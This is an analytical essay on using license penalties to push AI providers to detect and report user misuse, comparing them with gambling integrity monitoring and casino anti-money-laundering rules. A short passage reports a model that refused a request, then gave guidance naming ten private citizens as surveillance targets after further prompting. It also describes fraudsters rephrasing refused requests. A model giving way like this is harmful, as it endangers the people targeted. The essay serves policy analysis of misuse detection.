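# License penalties as an incentive for AI providers to detect misuse

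## The proposal and the argument for it

AI providers are companies that run AI models for other people on servers they own or rent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. This lets providers see what users do with the models, and some users commit crimes. Misuse means that people use a model to cause harm, for example through fraud, hacking, weapons work or planned violence. It doesn't include harm that a model does on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds: hacking, campaigns to sway public opinion, surveillance, fraud, dangerous biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another company's outputs. Distillation is a borderline case because it first hurts the provider.

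Misuse detection means finding such cases in the provider's own traffic and accounts, through automated screening, investigation or both. Providers already do some of this. The proposal is to make it a condition of a license, an official permission that a firm needs to operate or release a product. A provider that searched badly, or not at all, could lose its license. The precedent is gambling regulation, under which casinos and bookmakers must watch their customers for cheating and crime or risk losing their licenses.

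### What the provider can see

In a hypothetical fraud ring, twelve people in one office sell shares in a gold-trading company that does not exist. They use thirty accounts with one AI provider, pay for them with four bank cards, and have the model write dating profiles, translate messages to victims and list each evening how much money each victim has left. The last detail is based on a real case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the operators of a Cambodian romance scam, which OpenAI shut down, had ChatGPT produce daily reports with an estimated "kill" value for each target.

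When a victim complains, the police get a username on a messaging app and a bank transfer. The AI provider has the conversations, including those between supervisors and staff that no victim sees, and payment details. OpenAI lists names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history among the data that governments request from it, along with users' text and files and the model's outputs. A provider can also compare accounts. Anthropic described traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in which separate accounts showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Similarly, only someone with the records of all thirty accounts could see that they were using the same four cards.

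A government can demand such records, but it has to know whose to ask for. OpenAI's policy (2026) requires valid legal process (a warrant or its equivalent for the content of conversations) and enough information to identify the account unambiguously. It makes an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. A detective who has only a username from a messaging app cannot identify the account, and a fraud case does not qualify for the exception.

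The number of government requests is consistent with this. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received 2 requests for content, 20 for other account data and no emergency requests, excluding national security orders, which it reports separately. Those 22 requests concerned at most 63 accounts. In the following six months, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Many of those bans had nothing to do with misuse, because the figure includes breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries. But if only one ban in a thousand concerned misuse, that would still be 11,400 accounts. OpenAI receives more government requests, though still very few for a service of ChatGPT's size. Its total for the same three types rose from 309 in the second half of 2025 to 794 in the first half of 2026, the latter according to OpenAI's *Trust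 & transparency*.

Providers also depend on others, because each provider sees only the part of a crime that passes through its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of another Cambodian network, which combined investment, romance and gambling scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Criminals can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker seeing how it is used. Anthropic found that a consultant in Mali had used Claude to engineer a phone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped the engineering work but left the platform running. No penalty would let providers see that kind of use.

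### Refusing, flagging, investigating, banning, reporting

"Stopping" misuse involves at least five separate acts, though people often speak of it as one. A provider can be good at some of these acts while hardly attempting the others.

Suppose a member of the ring asks the model for a message in which a tax officer threatens a victim with arrest, and the model refuses. The refusal takes place inside one conversation, and the provider's employees may never learn of it. The fraudster can then rephrase the request, for example by asking for a translation of "a letter from our legal department". Something like this happened in a case Anthropic disclosed. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a user linked to Chinese municipal security, but after further prompting it gave guidance for suppressing dissent that named ten private citizens as targets.

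Flagging means marking a conversation or account for attention. This is usually done by a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels requests, answers or accounts as harmful or harmless. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers along with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal files. A flag may have mild consequences. OpenAI explains on a help page about its services for individuals that its automated tools typically lead to a warning or a blocked answer, and to a ban only in a very limited set of cases. The ring is hard to flag from any single message, because a translated sentence about an activation fee looks like ordinary business unless it is seen to recur in forty conversations, each with a different lonely person.

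An investigation starts when a person looks at the flagged account in context. At OpenAI, trained reviewers decide whether the activity breaks the rules, needs closer review or can be dismissed. In the invented case, a reviewer would notice the shared bank cards, pull up the other accounts and find the evening tables of victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* adds a step, attribution, in which investigators try to work out who is behind the activity. It also lists outside partners and public sources as sources of leads, so an investigation can also begin without a flag.

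When OpenAI bans a user, it aims to disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and detect attempts to open new ones. The ring loses its translator, but its twelve members still have their office and their list of victims, and they can sign up with a rival provider the same afternoon.

The authorities get involved only when providers report misuse, which they do selectively. Most of OpenAI's enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It bans accounts for child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such cases. There is no equally clear threshold for reporting fraud in these documents, although OpenAI shared indicators with the relevant authorities in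 the Cambodian case that began with WhatsApp.

Detection, as defined above, consists of flagging and investigating. A license condition would have to require detection explicitly, because a provider could satisfy a requirement for "safeguards" with a model that refuses well, employ no investigators, and never find out that the ring existed. The condition would also have to require reporting, since a provider required only to detect misuse could find the ring, ban it and tell no one.

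### License penalties, fines and liability

A license penalty is the suspension, restriction or withdrawal of a license because its holder broke the conditions. A fine is a sum that the law sets for a breach. Liability is a duty to pay damages to people who suffered harm, and a court decides on it afterward. The three would be imposed on the provider in the ring example in quite different ways, though commentators tend to group them together as "consequences".

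| | Who decides | When | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| License penalty | A regulator, usually with a right of appeal | On a breach of the conditions, even with no known victim | The right to operate or release the product, and the revenue that goes with it |
| Fine | A regulator or a court | After a breach of a rule | A sum, often with a legal maximum |
| Liability | A court, when a victim sues | After the harm, sometimes years after | Damages in proportion to the harm the victim can prove |

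An inspector who finds that the provider has no working detection could suspend the license before anyone has complained about the gold company. A regulator with power only to fine could impose a penalty, but a large company might treat it as a running cost. A liability claim would require a victim who had lost her savings, had somehow learned that the fraudsters used this provider's model, and could persuade a court that the provider owed her a duty and that its failure caused her loss.

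The general case for licensing fits the problem fairly well. In *Licensing*, a draft chapter on internet gambling, Cabot argues that licenses are most valuable where violations are hard to detect or enforcement after the fact has limited use. He would consider people unfit to hold a license if they fail to take measures against cheating by others, and AI providers would have a similar duty under the proposal. But Cabot prefers plain standards with enforcement wherever these work reasonably efficiently. He argues that licensing tries to predict how a firm will behave, while standards control what it does. Licensing also keeps out small competitors, since an established company can bear the delay and expense of an application more easily than a new one.

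In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away" (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). The idea has returned to Congress in a bill that would require permits for work on "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). To give providers an incentive to detect misuse, a permit to build a model would also need a condition about monitoring the model's users.

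### Five premises

The claim that a license penalty would make providers build detection that works depends on five premises.

1. The penalty is large enough and likely enough to outweigh the cost of looking.
2. It falls on failing to look, and not on what looking reveals.
3. More effort would find more misuse, at a tolerable rate of error.
4. The search is lawful, and users accept it.
5. A regulator can tell working detection from paperwork.

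If all five premises hold, even a provider that cares only about profit will search properly for misuse. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on goodwill, but it fails if any one premise is false.

Premise 1 explains why a provider would try to detect misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on AI video generators, observes that developers have commercial reasons to release and share models as fast as possible, and that regulation, liability and transparency can significantly counter them. Whether a license penalty is a strong enough incentive depends on its size, the cost of detection and how much detection lowers the chance of the penalty. Suppose a detection program costs $40 million a year and losing the license would cost $4 billion. The program pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of losing the license by more than one percentage point. But if everyone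 knows the regulator will never suspend a large provider, because millions of harmless users would also lose their service, that chance is zero with or without the program, and the $4 billion penalty gives the provider no incentive to detect misuse.

Premise 2 concerns what triggers the penalty. A duty-based penalty punishes the lack of an adequate detection program, whether or not harm followed. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that US senators have discussed a similar "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators also want a power to block unsafe models, which would come close to a license penalty (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has proposed the opposite kind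 of trigger, with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products people use to facilitate crimes (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, 2026). If the penalty depends only on the crime, a provider that detects the fraud ring produces evidence against itself.

Premise 3 concerns what spending on detection achieves. A provider with no investigators would surely find something after hiring ten. What the next hundred would add is much less clear, since lowering the threshold for a flag catches more translators and gold traders who are honest, along with the fraudsters. These false positives are common enough to matter. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and reversed about 42,000, or roughly one in ten. The appeals cover bans of every sort, and most banned users did not appeal, so the number of mistaken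 misuse bans could be well above or below what the ratio suggests.

Premise 4 is needed because even an accurate search may be illegal or unacceptable to customers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers monitoring by cloud companies, which rent out the computers that models run on. It describes ways to protect privacy, such as keeping and inspecting logs only when a high-precision filter indicates misuse, but still questions whether monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable. Model providers are better placed than cloud companies to monitor because they already process the conversations, but their customers can switch to an open-weight model if they dislike being monitored.

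Premise 5 concerns the regulator. A provider threatened with a penalty will want to show that it has a detection program, and a policy document with a dashboard costs less than a program that catches people. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart, even in cases that a provider has chosen to publish. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that little detail is available on whether content classifiers worked in a surveillance case that OpenAI disclosed as Operation Peer Review. An inspector with legal powers could demand more information than researchers get, so this casts doubt on the premise but does not refute it.

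### Two providers

Two hypothetical providers have the same number of users and, though nobody knows it, the same amount of misuse. One employs sixty investigators, who find 500 cases in a year, including the gold-trading ring. It bans the accounts and reports every case. The other employs no investigators, finds no cases and truthfully reports none. A regulator that based penalties on the number of reported cases would punish the first provider.

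If the penalty depends on harm, it is likely to fall on the provider that searched. Its files contain 500 dated records of people using its model for crime, which prosecutors or plaintiffs could use if they obtained them. The rival that did not search has no such files, and people defrauded with its model may never learn which model was used. Managers at both companies can foresee this, which gives the rival a reason not to search and the first company a reason to cut its investigators' budget.

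A duty-based penalty should fall on the rival, but the regulator would have to know that the rival reported zero cases because it did not look. The count alone cannot show this. Real counts are no easier to interpret. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC and Anthropic made 15,079. The gap might come from the number of users, how many of them upload images, how hard each company searches, or some mixture, so a regulator with only the two totals could not tell which company was searching harder.

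## How casinos and bookmakers came to monitor for cheating and crime

A fixed football match costs a bookmaker money, because the people who arranged the result collect on their bets. A casino makes money when a drug dealer gambles away his takings or an addict cannot stop. Operators' licenses now require them to watch for all three, but British bookmakers were already reporting suspected fixers before a license condition required it. Casinos have had to look for criminal money under threat of losing their licenses, and regulators keep finding that some of them did too little.

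### How a betting alert works

In integrity monitoring, a gambling operator searches its own bets and customers for match-fixing, cheating and related crime. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 5.0 on the outsider in a minor tennis match, so that a winning $1 bet returns $5. A bet at those odds makes sense only for someone who thinks the outsider has more than a one-in-five chance of winning. Within ten minutes, twelve new accounts stake $500 each. If the favorite has agreed to lose, the bookmaker will pay out $30,000 on stakes of $6,000, a loss of $24,000 before subtracting what it keeps from other customers' bets on the favorite.

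The bookmaker cuts the odds to 3.0 and then to 2.0. At 2.0 the bet is worth making only for someone who thinks the outsider has a better than even chance, so most honest customers who liked the old price lose interest. A customer who knows the result keeps betting because he will still double his money. The price cut therefore protects the bookmaker and helps it spot customers who know the result.

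ESSA (2016), an alert body set up by bookmakers and now called the International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), bases its definition on this test, looking for unexpected bets of unusual size or volume that continue even after significant price corrections. Walsh (2026), in *MGA Review*, lists other signs that operators licensed in Malta commonly use, including clusters of bets on one market within a short time and accounts that share personal or technical identifiers.

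The bookmaker then posts an alert on a shared platform, and the other members must quickly say whether they have seen the same pattern. The bookmaker needs their answers to help distinguish a fix from its own pricing mistake, which would also attract a rush of money. If several members confirm the pattern, the association reports it to the sport's governing body and advises the members concerned to report it to their national regulators. The sport or the police must then prove that somebody fixed the match, which can take phone records, interviews and a good deal of time.

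In 2012 the association flagged 109 irregular cases but referred only six to the authorities, according to SBC News' *ESSA 2012 European Match Fixing Report* (2013).

### Which came first, self-interest or the license

In 2003 Betfair, a British betting exchange, noticed odd betting on eight races that involved the same jockey. In each race, one or more of the same five accounts had bet that his horse would lose, and it lost. One account belonged to a gambler whom the Jockey Club, then racing's regulator, had already banned for buying inside information from jockeys. The Jockey Club investigated and brought the case before its disciplinary panel, according to a summary of the later litigation by the barristers' chambers 5RB (2005).

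Britain's Gambling Act passed in 2005, and its licensing system took effect in 2007. By then, bookmakers and sports regulators already exchanged information routinely. In January 2004 the Jockey Club and the Association of British Bookmakers signed an agreement to share betting information, which replaced an informal arrangement (Jockey Club, 2004). Betfair lists agreements with a darts regulator in December 2003, the International Cricket Council in January 2004 and British greyhound racing in January 2005.

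The wider European system followed a scandal in January 2005, when the German referee Robert Hoyzer admitted to fixing games for money. By March, German football had hired Betradar, a company with contacts at more than a hundred betting firms, to watch for strange betting patterns (DW's *Germany To Use Bet Warning System* (2005)). ESSA began the same year with six operators, according to IBIA's *20 Years of Integrity and the Road Ahead*. In *Sports Integrity*, a set of slides from his time as ESSA's chairman, O'Kane calls it an industry-led early warning system that builds on the checks each operator already ran.

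Self-interest came before regulation, though the order of dates makes the case look slightly stronger than it is. The Jockey Club told a parliamentary committee on the draft gambling bill that it had been calling for such regulation since 1999, so bookmakers who signed agreements in 2004 could expect a law. They could also lose from it. The Gambling Commission, the regulator that the Act created, considered whether to limit the types of bet on offer or make bookmakers pay a levy to sports bodies. In October 2007 it found no evidence that either would improve integrity. Bookmakers had a better argument against such measures if they policed themselves, and this was probably part of their motive.

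Nor does every operator lose money on a fix. A traditional bookmaker takes the other side of the bet. An exchange like Betfair matches customers against each other and keeps a commission, so it gets paid whether or not somebody has bought the result. Sportingintelligence describes a tennis match before which Betfair customers had themselves pointed out an unusual six-figure gamble. Some bookmakers suspended betting, while Betfair, along with William Hill, kept taking bets and Betfair reported the pattern to the authorities. (Keeping a market open can also preserve evidence, so this doesn't show that commission was the reason.)

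An exchange stands to lose its honest customers, whom the fixers cheat. Cabot makes the same point about gambling in general: people will play only if they believe the games are fair, and one operator's cheating can make them distrust the whole industry. This gives firms a commercial motive to monitor, but it is weaker and slower than an immediate $24,000 loss, and a firm may hope that its competitors will protect the industry's reputation.

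Voluntary sharing also left gaps. Betdaq, a smaller exchange, at first declined to sign an agreement with the Jockey Club because it thought the terms gave innocent customers too little protection. It signed a later version after negotiating the terms.

### What the license added

A bookmaker that spots a match-fixer can protect itself without telling anyone, by shortening the odds, capping the stake or closing the account. The fixer will then cheat a competitor instead. Bookmakers therefore have a stronger motive to detect fixing than to report it, and the difference licensing made was in reporting.

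Condition 15.1.2 of a British betting license, set out in the Gambling Commission's *Reporting suspicion of offences etc*, requires operators to tell the Commission as soon as reasonably practicable about anything they know or suspect may relate to a gambling offense. They must also tell the sport's governing body about suspected breaches of its betting rules. Commenting on an early version of the condition, the law firm Olswang said that operators that fail to pass on such information put their licenses at risk.

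This condition applies to what an operator knows or suspects, and does not specify how hard the operator must look. A bookmaker with no monitoring would have nothing to report under it, but would lose money to match-fixers. The British system relies on that financial motive for much of its monitoring. The Sports Betting Integrity Panel (2010), which advised the government, proposed an intelligence unit inside the Commission and said the unit should rely on operators' everyday risk management to monitor general movements in the betting market, rather than do so itself.

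About three years into the new system, the panel also asked for more consistency and transparency in decisions to report. Sports bodies did value the binding license conditions. The Sports Betting Group's *SBG response to Gambling Commission consultation on the prevention of crime* (2015) called them critical because they gave operators clear duties. But sports bodies receive the reports and do not pay for the monitoring, so they could be expected to favor the conditions.

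Malta's gambling regulator reviewed licensees that had filed few or no suspicious betting reports since reporting became compulsory, with fieldwork from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025. Many had strict betting limits and a cautious choice of markets, and some had dropped events such as certain youth competitions, so match-fixers had little reason to bet with them. Several others investigated only when an outside monitoring body alerted them. The regulator warned that suspicious activity was less likely to be discovered if no alert came.

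The reviewers could thus distinguish operators that had few suspicious bets to report from those that weren't watching for them. However, they relied on meetings, documents and follow-up questions and did not test the monitoring with staged suspicious bets, so an operator with poor monitoring could have passed by describing it well. According to Walsh, the regulator also found that operators sometimes described practices that were missing from their written policies.

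In the United States, the requirement to monitor came with the legal betting market. The Supreme Court struck down the federal restriction on sports betting in May 2018, and states that legalized it could write integrity rules into their first licenses. They could draw on the monitoring system that bookmakers had already devised for themselves, which became a way to satisfy regulators. IBIA's *Sports Betting Integrity Report 2025* lists 32 US states, along with the Netherlands, Germany, Ontario and Brazil, where IBIA's services are licensed, approved or meet regulatory requirements.

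A well-known American case shows how commercial caution and reporting fit together. In April 2023 a man at a betting counter in Cincinnati's baseball stadium tried to bet $100,000 on Louisiana State to beat Alabama in a college baseball game. Alabama's coach had told him that the team's starting pitcher would not play. Staff protected the bookmaker by limiting him to $15,000 and refusing his further bets. A monitoring company extended the protection to others by alerting its clients and regulators. Ohio halted betting on Alabama's games, and the university fired the coach within a week.

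### What the alerts catch and miss

IBIA reported 300 alerts about suspicious betting in 2025, including 110 on football and 74 on tennis. The annual totals from 2021 to 2024 were 236, 285, 187 and 232. It reported 70 alerts in the first quarter of 2026 and 76 in the second. Its more than 90 member companies take over $300 billion in bets a year. IBIA monitors over 1.5 million events a year and raises roughly one alert for every 5,000.

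IBIA data also contributed to findings, announced in 2025, that 54 matches had been corrupt, and to sanctions on 24 players, teams and officials. Dividing 54 by 300 would not give a success rate, because cases take a long time and some of those matches may date from earlier years. Still, a sports tribunal or a court has established that particular alerts were right, and few other kinds of monitoring get such feedback.

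Nobody has a true count of fixed matches, so it is unclear how much fixing goes undetected. IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) partly attributes the 29% rise in alerts over 2024 to wider coverage and better analysis, so the increase does not necessarily mean more corruption. Sportradar, a sports data company, counted 1,108 suspected manipulations across more than 850,000 events in 2024, according to Front Office Sports' *Sports Betting Is Growing, but Match-Fixing Continues to Drop* (2025), almost five times IBIA's 232 alerts for that year. The two organizations monitor different events and apply different tests.

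Bookmakers can also see only the betting that reaches them. In the summer of 2005 the Finnish football club Allianssi, with a new owner, a new coach and several new players, lost 8–0 to Haka. Play the Game (2005) reported that the odds had moved strangely at betting companies in Asia, but that observers detected nothing irregular at European bookmakers. Licensed European firms in a shared alert system would therefore have had no suspicious betting to report.

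### When the customer's crime pays the casino

On average, a casino makes money from its customers regardless of where their money came from. A criminal who gambles regularly and has a steady cash income is a very good customer, and each question about the source of his money risks losing him to a competitor. All or nearly all of the casino's motive to ask must therefore come from the threat of license penalties.

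Mathew Bowyer, whose clients included the interpreter of the baseball star Shohei Ohtani, ran an illegal bookmaking business in California and gambled heavily in Las Vegas. In 2025 the Nevada Gaming Commission fined three casino companies in cases that involved him. It fined Resorts World Las Vegas $10.5 million in March, MGM Resorts $8.5 million in April and Caesars $7.8 million in November. The MGM case also concerned another illegal bookmaker, Wayne Nix. All three companies kept their licenses. MGM Resorts took in about $17 billion in 2024, so its fine equaled a little over four hours of revenue.

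Nevada was harder on one individual. In December 2024 it revoked the personal gaming license of a former president of the MGM Grand, who had pleaded guilty in federal court that January to failing to report suspicious transactions by Nix. Revoking one executive's license does not close a hotel or put thousands of people out of work. In Britain, senior managers of gambling companies also hold personal licenses, which the Commission can suspend or revoke if it finds serious failings in money-laundering controls.

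British cases show in more detail what poor detection looks like. In March 2023 the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million, then a record, for failings in customer protection and money-laundering controls. One customer had opened an account and spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. The Gambling Commission said it had seriously considered suspending the license but decided against it because the company accepted its failings and moved quickly to fix them.

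Two and a half years later, the Gambling Commission's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing casework trends* (2025) described similar problems elsewhere. Some casinos assessed a customer's risk only once his spending passed a threshold, even if there had been other warning signs from the start, and some set the threshold too high. Staff accepted bank statements that showed large deposits from third parties or more money going out than coming in. Some automated models scored a customer only after a certain amount of activity, so a new customer could move large sums unexamined. Other models were trained on past suspicious activity reports and missed warning signs absent from those reports. At some firms, staff who received an alert could not see what had caused it.

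These casinos had detection programs, with models, thresholds and compliance staff, and it's hard to think of a commercial reason for most of that expense. Licensing had led them to spend the money, but the programs still didn't work, at least in the cases the Commission chose to publish. The bulletin collects failures from recent casework and doesn't give a failure rate, so the typical British casino may be much better.

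The Gambling Commission can review, suspend or revoke a casino's license, or impose a fine, for inadequate controls alone. This duty-based design is close to what supporters of license penalties want for AI. The Commission's *Regulatory action* says this is "not a zero-failure regime" and that the Commission reserves robust action for persistent or material breaches. Under the motto "show me, don't tell me", the Commission also checks how controls work in practice, not just on paper. Its inspectors ask what an algorithm scores, how it weighs each factor and what triggers an escalation, and then check how it treated particular customers.

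### Crown and Star

In 2018 the gambling regulator in the Australian state of Victoria reviewed Crown Melbourne, the state's only casino, and found it suitable to keep its license. In 2019 journalists published allegations that criminals were laundering money through Crown's casinos. An inquiry in New South Wales found in February 2021 that Crown was unsuitable to run its new Sydney casino, and that October a royal commission in Victoria found it unsuitable to hold the Melbourne license as well.

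The royal commission nevertheless advised against immediate cancellation, because closure would harm the state's economy and people who had done nothing wrong. Victoria appointed a special manager to oversee the casino for two years, who could inspect its records and give it directions. Crown would then lose its license unless the regulator was satisfied that it had reformed. In 2022 the regulator fined Crown A$80 million for disguising gambling withdrawals on Chinese bank cards as hotel charges, and A$120 million for failing to protect gamblers from harm. In March 2024 the regulator decided that Crown could keep the license.

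The Star in Sydney had used the same trick with the bank cards. A review found it unsuitable in September 2022, and the following month the New South Wales regulator suspended its license and fined it A$100 million. The casino stayed open because the regulator appointed a manager to hold the license. In 2024 a second inquiry found the company still unsuitable, and the regulator fined it another A$15 million and left the manager in place.

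| Company | Finding | Fines by the state regulator | What happened to the license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown Melbourne | Unsuitable, October 2021 | A$80 million and A$120 million in 2022 | Kept under a special manager, confirmed in March 2024 |
| The Star Sydney | Unsuitable, September 2022; still unsuitable, 2024 | A$100 million in 2022, A$15 million in 2024 | Suspended, with the casino open under an appointed manager |

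One reading is that the threat was empty. If a state will not close a casino after finding it unfit to hold a license, it is hard to see when it would. Cabot notes that governments tend to put their own economic interests first where they rely heavily on gambling taxes, and large casinos also employ many people. In the United States, at least, procedure also makes it harder to revoke a license. Rose (2014), in *As if They Were Doing Us a Favor*, explains that an applicant for a casino license has almost no rights, but a license is property once granted, so the state cannot take it away without notice and a hearing. The state must also have spelled out in advance what the operator may not do.

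At Crown, the license let the state do more than choose between a fine and closure. The state put an outside manager inside the business and set a date on which the license would end by default. Crown therefore had to show that it should keep the license, and the government did not have to make the difficult decision to cancel it. The regulator judged that this worked. The Star also had a manager but had not reformed two years later, so the outcome also depends on the company.

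The Australian record is weaker on detection, because the failings went undiscovered for so long. Crown passed its 2018 review, and the failings were exposed only by journalists and then by inquiries that could compel witnesses and documents. A casino that expects to pass its regular review has little reason to fear for its license, however severe the penalty would be.

### Which of these AI misuse resembles

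Most AI misuse is more like dirty money in a casino than a fixed match. The gold-trading ring pays the provider for its thirty accounts and defrauds people who are strangers to the provider. Distillation is an exception because the provider is the victim, so it has the same reasons to look for misuse as a bookmaker has to look for match-fixing. For fraud, hacking or planned violence, a regulator could not simply rely on the firm's everyday risk management, as the British panel proposed to do with bookmakers, because the provider would not lose $24,000 each time it missed a case.

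But an AI provider has much less to gain from tolerating criminals than a casino does. The ring's 30 accounts bring in $600 a month, while a single high roller can lose millions. A provider is unlikely to shelter fraudsters for their subscription fees. It is more likely to neglect to look for them, because investigators cost money and victims do not know whom to complain to. A license penalty should therefore be easier to set than in Las Vegas, because it has to outweigh only the cost of searching, while a casino's penalty must also outweigh the profit from criminals.

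AI providers also face weaker commercial pressure from honest customers. People leave a betting exchange if they think other users have paid to fix the result, because they are the ones who lose money. A law firm that uses a model to summarize contracts may dislike the publicity when a stranger uses the same model to write fake dating profiles, but its summaries are as good as before.

The comparison with bookmakers fits worst on detection. A bet has an amount, odds, a time, an account and an event whose result is soon public. The odds indicate how likely the outcome was supposed to be, so a computer can measure how far the betting departs from expectation. An AI provider has no such number for how surprising a request is, such as one to translate a sentence about an activation fee, and it cannot cut the odds to see whether the user persists. It also usually never learns how things turned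 out.

Casino controls on dirty money apply better to AI providers because, like misuse detection, they depend on judging a person from scattered signs. Accounts that share a device or payment card look as suspicious at an AI provider as at a bookmaker, and an inspector could question a provider about its classifiers much as the Gambling Commission questions casinos about their algorithms. But casinos must establish who their customers are and, for risky ones, where their money comes from, while an AI provider may have only an email address and a card number.

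Sharing alerts would also be harder for AI providers. A bookmaker can ask its competitors whether they have seen unusual bets on a particular tennis match. An AI provider that has found the gold-trading ring has no similar event to ask about that other providers would recognize. It can pass on card numbers, phone numbers or phrases from the ring's scripts, but if the ring signs up elsewhere with new cards and rewritten scripts, the next provider may have nothing to compare.

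## How the size, likelihood and trigger of a penalty change the effort to detect

Several British and Australian casinos had poor controls on criminal money even though they could lose their licenses for it. This would not greatly surprise economists who study law enforcement, because a huge penalty has little effect if nobody expects it, and penalizing a firm for whatever it finds gives it a reason not to search.

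### Size times probability

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as a choice people make when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. People who neither like nor dislike risk consider only the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. For them, a 5% chance of a $1 million fine is equivalent to a 50% chance of a $100,000 fine, because the expected penalty is $50,000 in both cases.

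Catching people is expensive, while raising a fine costs the government almost nothing. If offenders cared only about the product of size and probability, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few people and punish them enormously. Becker notes that judges or juries may then be unwilling to convict. Attitudes to risk also matter, because people who enjoy risk respond more to the probability of a penalty than to its size, while people who dislike risk do the opposite. Research that Becker cites on seven serious crimes in the United States usually found that probability had the larger effect. But those offenders were people like burglars and car thieves, and directors setting a compliance budget may well be more cautious.

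The same multiplication gives a rule for setting fines. If an offense does harm *h* and the authorities punish it with probability *p*, a fine of *h*/*p* makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. If a fraud costs its victim $50,000 and the authorities learn of it 5% of the time, the fine should be $50,000 / 0.05, or $1 million.

What a provider weighs against the cost of looking for misuse, however, is the reduction in its expected penalty. If it cares only about profit, it will buy a detection program that costs *M* only if

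expected penalty without the program − expected penalty with the program > *M*.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because he loses everything either way. An electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant may spend too little on running it safely, even though the plant could do billions of dollars of damage.

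Suppose a small AI provider is worth $100 million, and each year there is a 1% chance that somebody uses its model for an attack that does $1 billion of damage. A detection program would cut the chance to 0.2%, preventing $8 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, the provider pays for every attack, however careful it was. Since it can't lose more than $100 million, the program saves it only 0.8% of that, or $800,000 a year. If the program cost $900,000 a year, the provider would turn it down, although the program would prevent almost nine times that amount in expected harm.

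Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the program counts as proper care, buying it removes the provider's entire expected liability of $1 million (1% of $100 million), so the provider now buys the program at $900,000. Shavell shows that, in general, limited assets weaken a negligence rule less than they weaken strict liability, though they still weaken it. If the program cost $3 million, the provider would refuse it under either rule.

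Shavell considers several imperfect remedies. The state can make firms buy liability insurance, which works well if the insurer can see how careful a firm is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't see this, a fully insured firm has nothing at stake and may take less care than before. The state can require minimum assets, but this shuts out small firms that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. It can also regulate safety directly, as far as the regulator knows what to require. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, returned to the insurance and asset requirements as conditions for entering a harmful activity. A government could write either into an AI license.

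A license penalty, like liability, can take away at most the value of the business, which isn't much if the provider is close to bankruptcy. But a regulator can impose the penalty before an attack, while the business is still worth something.

### Making a firm police other people

In these examples, the provider's users commit the frauds. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalize people who did not commit a wrong but might have been able to prevent it. The question comes up with accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and with employers who hire workers without legal status. A gatekeeper is someone who can disrupt the wrong by refusing to cooperate. For example, a company that needs an audit to sell its shares can't easily defraud investors if the auditor won't sign.

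An AI provider seems a natural gatekeeper because it can refuse service to the gold-trading ring and has records the police lack. It is a weaker gatekeeper than the auditor, because the ring can switch to another provider or run an open-weight model.

Regulators in many industries already require private firms to police the businesses they deal with. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that must reserve the right to inspect those businesses and must pressure or punish the ones that break the rules. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a poor design would give the firms broad, unaccountable authority.

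### How a search can raise the firm's own bill

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that holding a company strictly liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from looking for them. An AI provider's users are customers, not employees, but the same reasoning applies if the provider has to pay for every case of misuse that the authorities learn about.

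Suppose people commit 1,000 frauds a year with a provider's model. If the provider does not search for them, the authorities learn of 5% and the provider pays 50 fines. If it does search, many fraudsters give up or go elsewhere, and only 400 cases remain. But the search produces flagged accounts and investigators' notes, so the authorities learn of half of those cases and the provider pays 200 fines. The search prevents 600 frauds and, at $1 million per fine, raises the provider's fines from $50 million to $200 million. The provider must also pay its investigators.

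Raising a fine of this kind gives the provider a stronger reason not to search. At $5 million a case, the provider pays $250 million without a search and $1 billion with one. A legislature that raised the fine because providers were searching too little would therefore discourage searching further.

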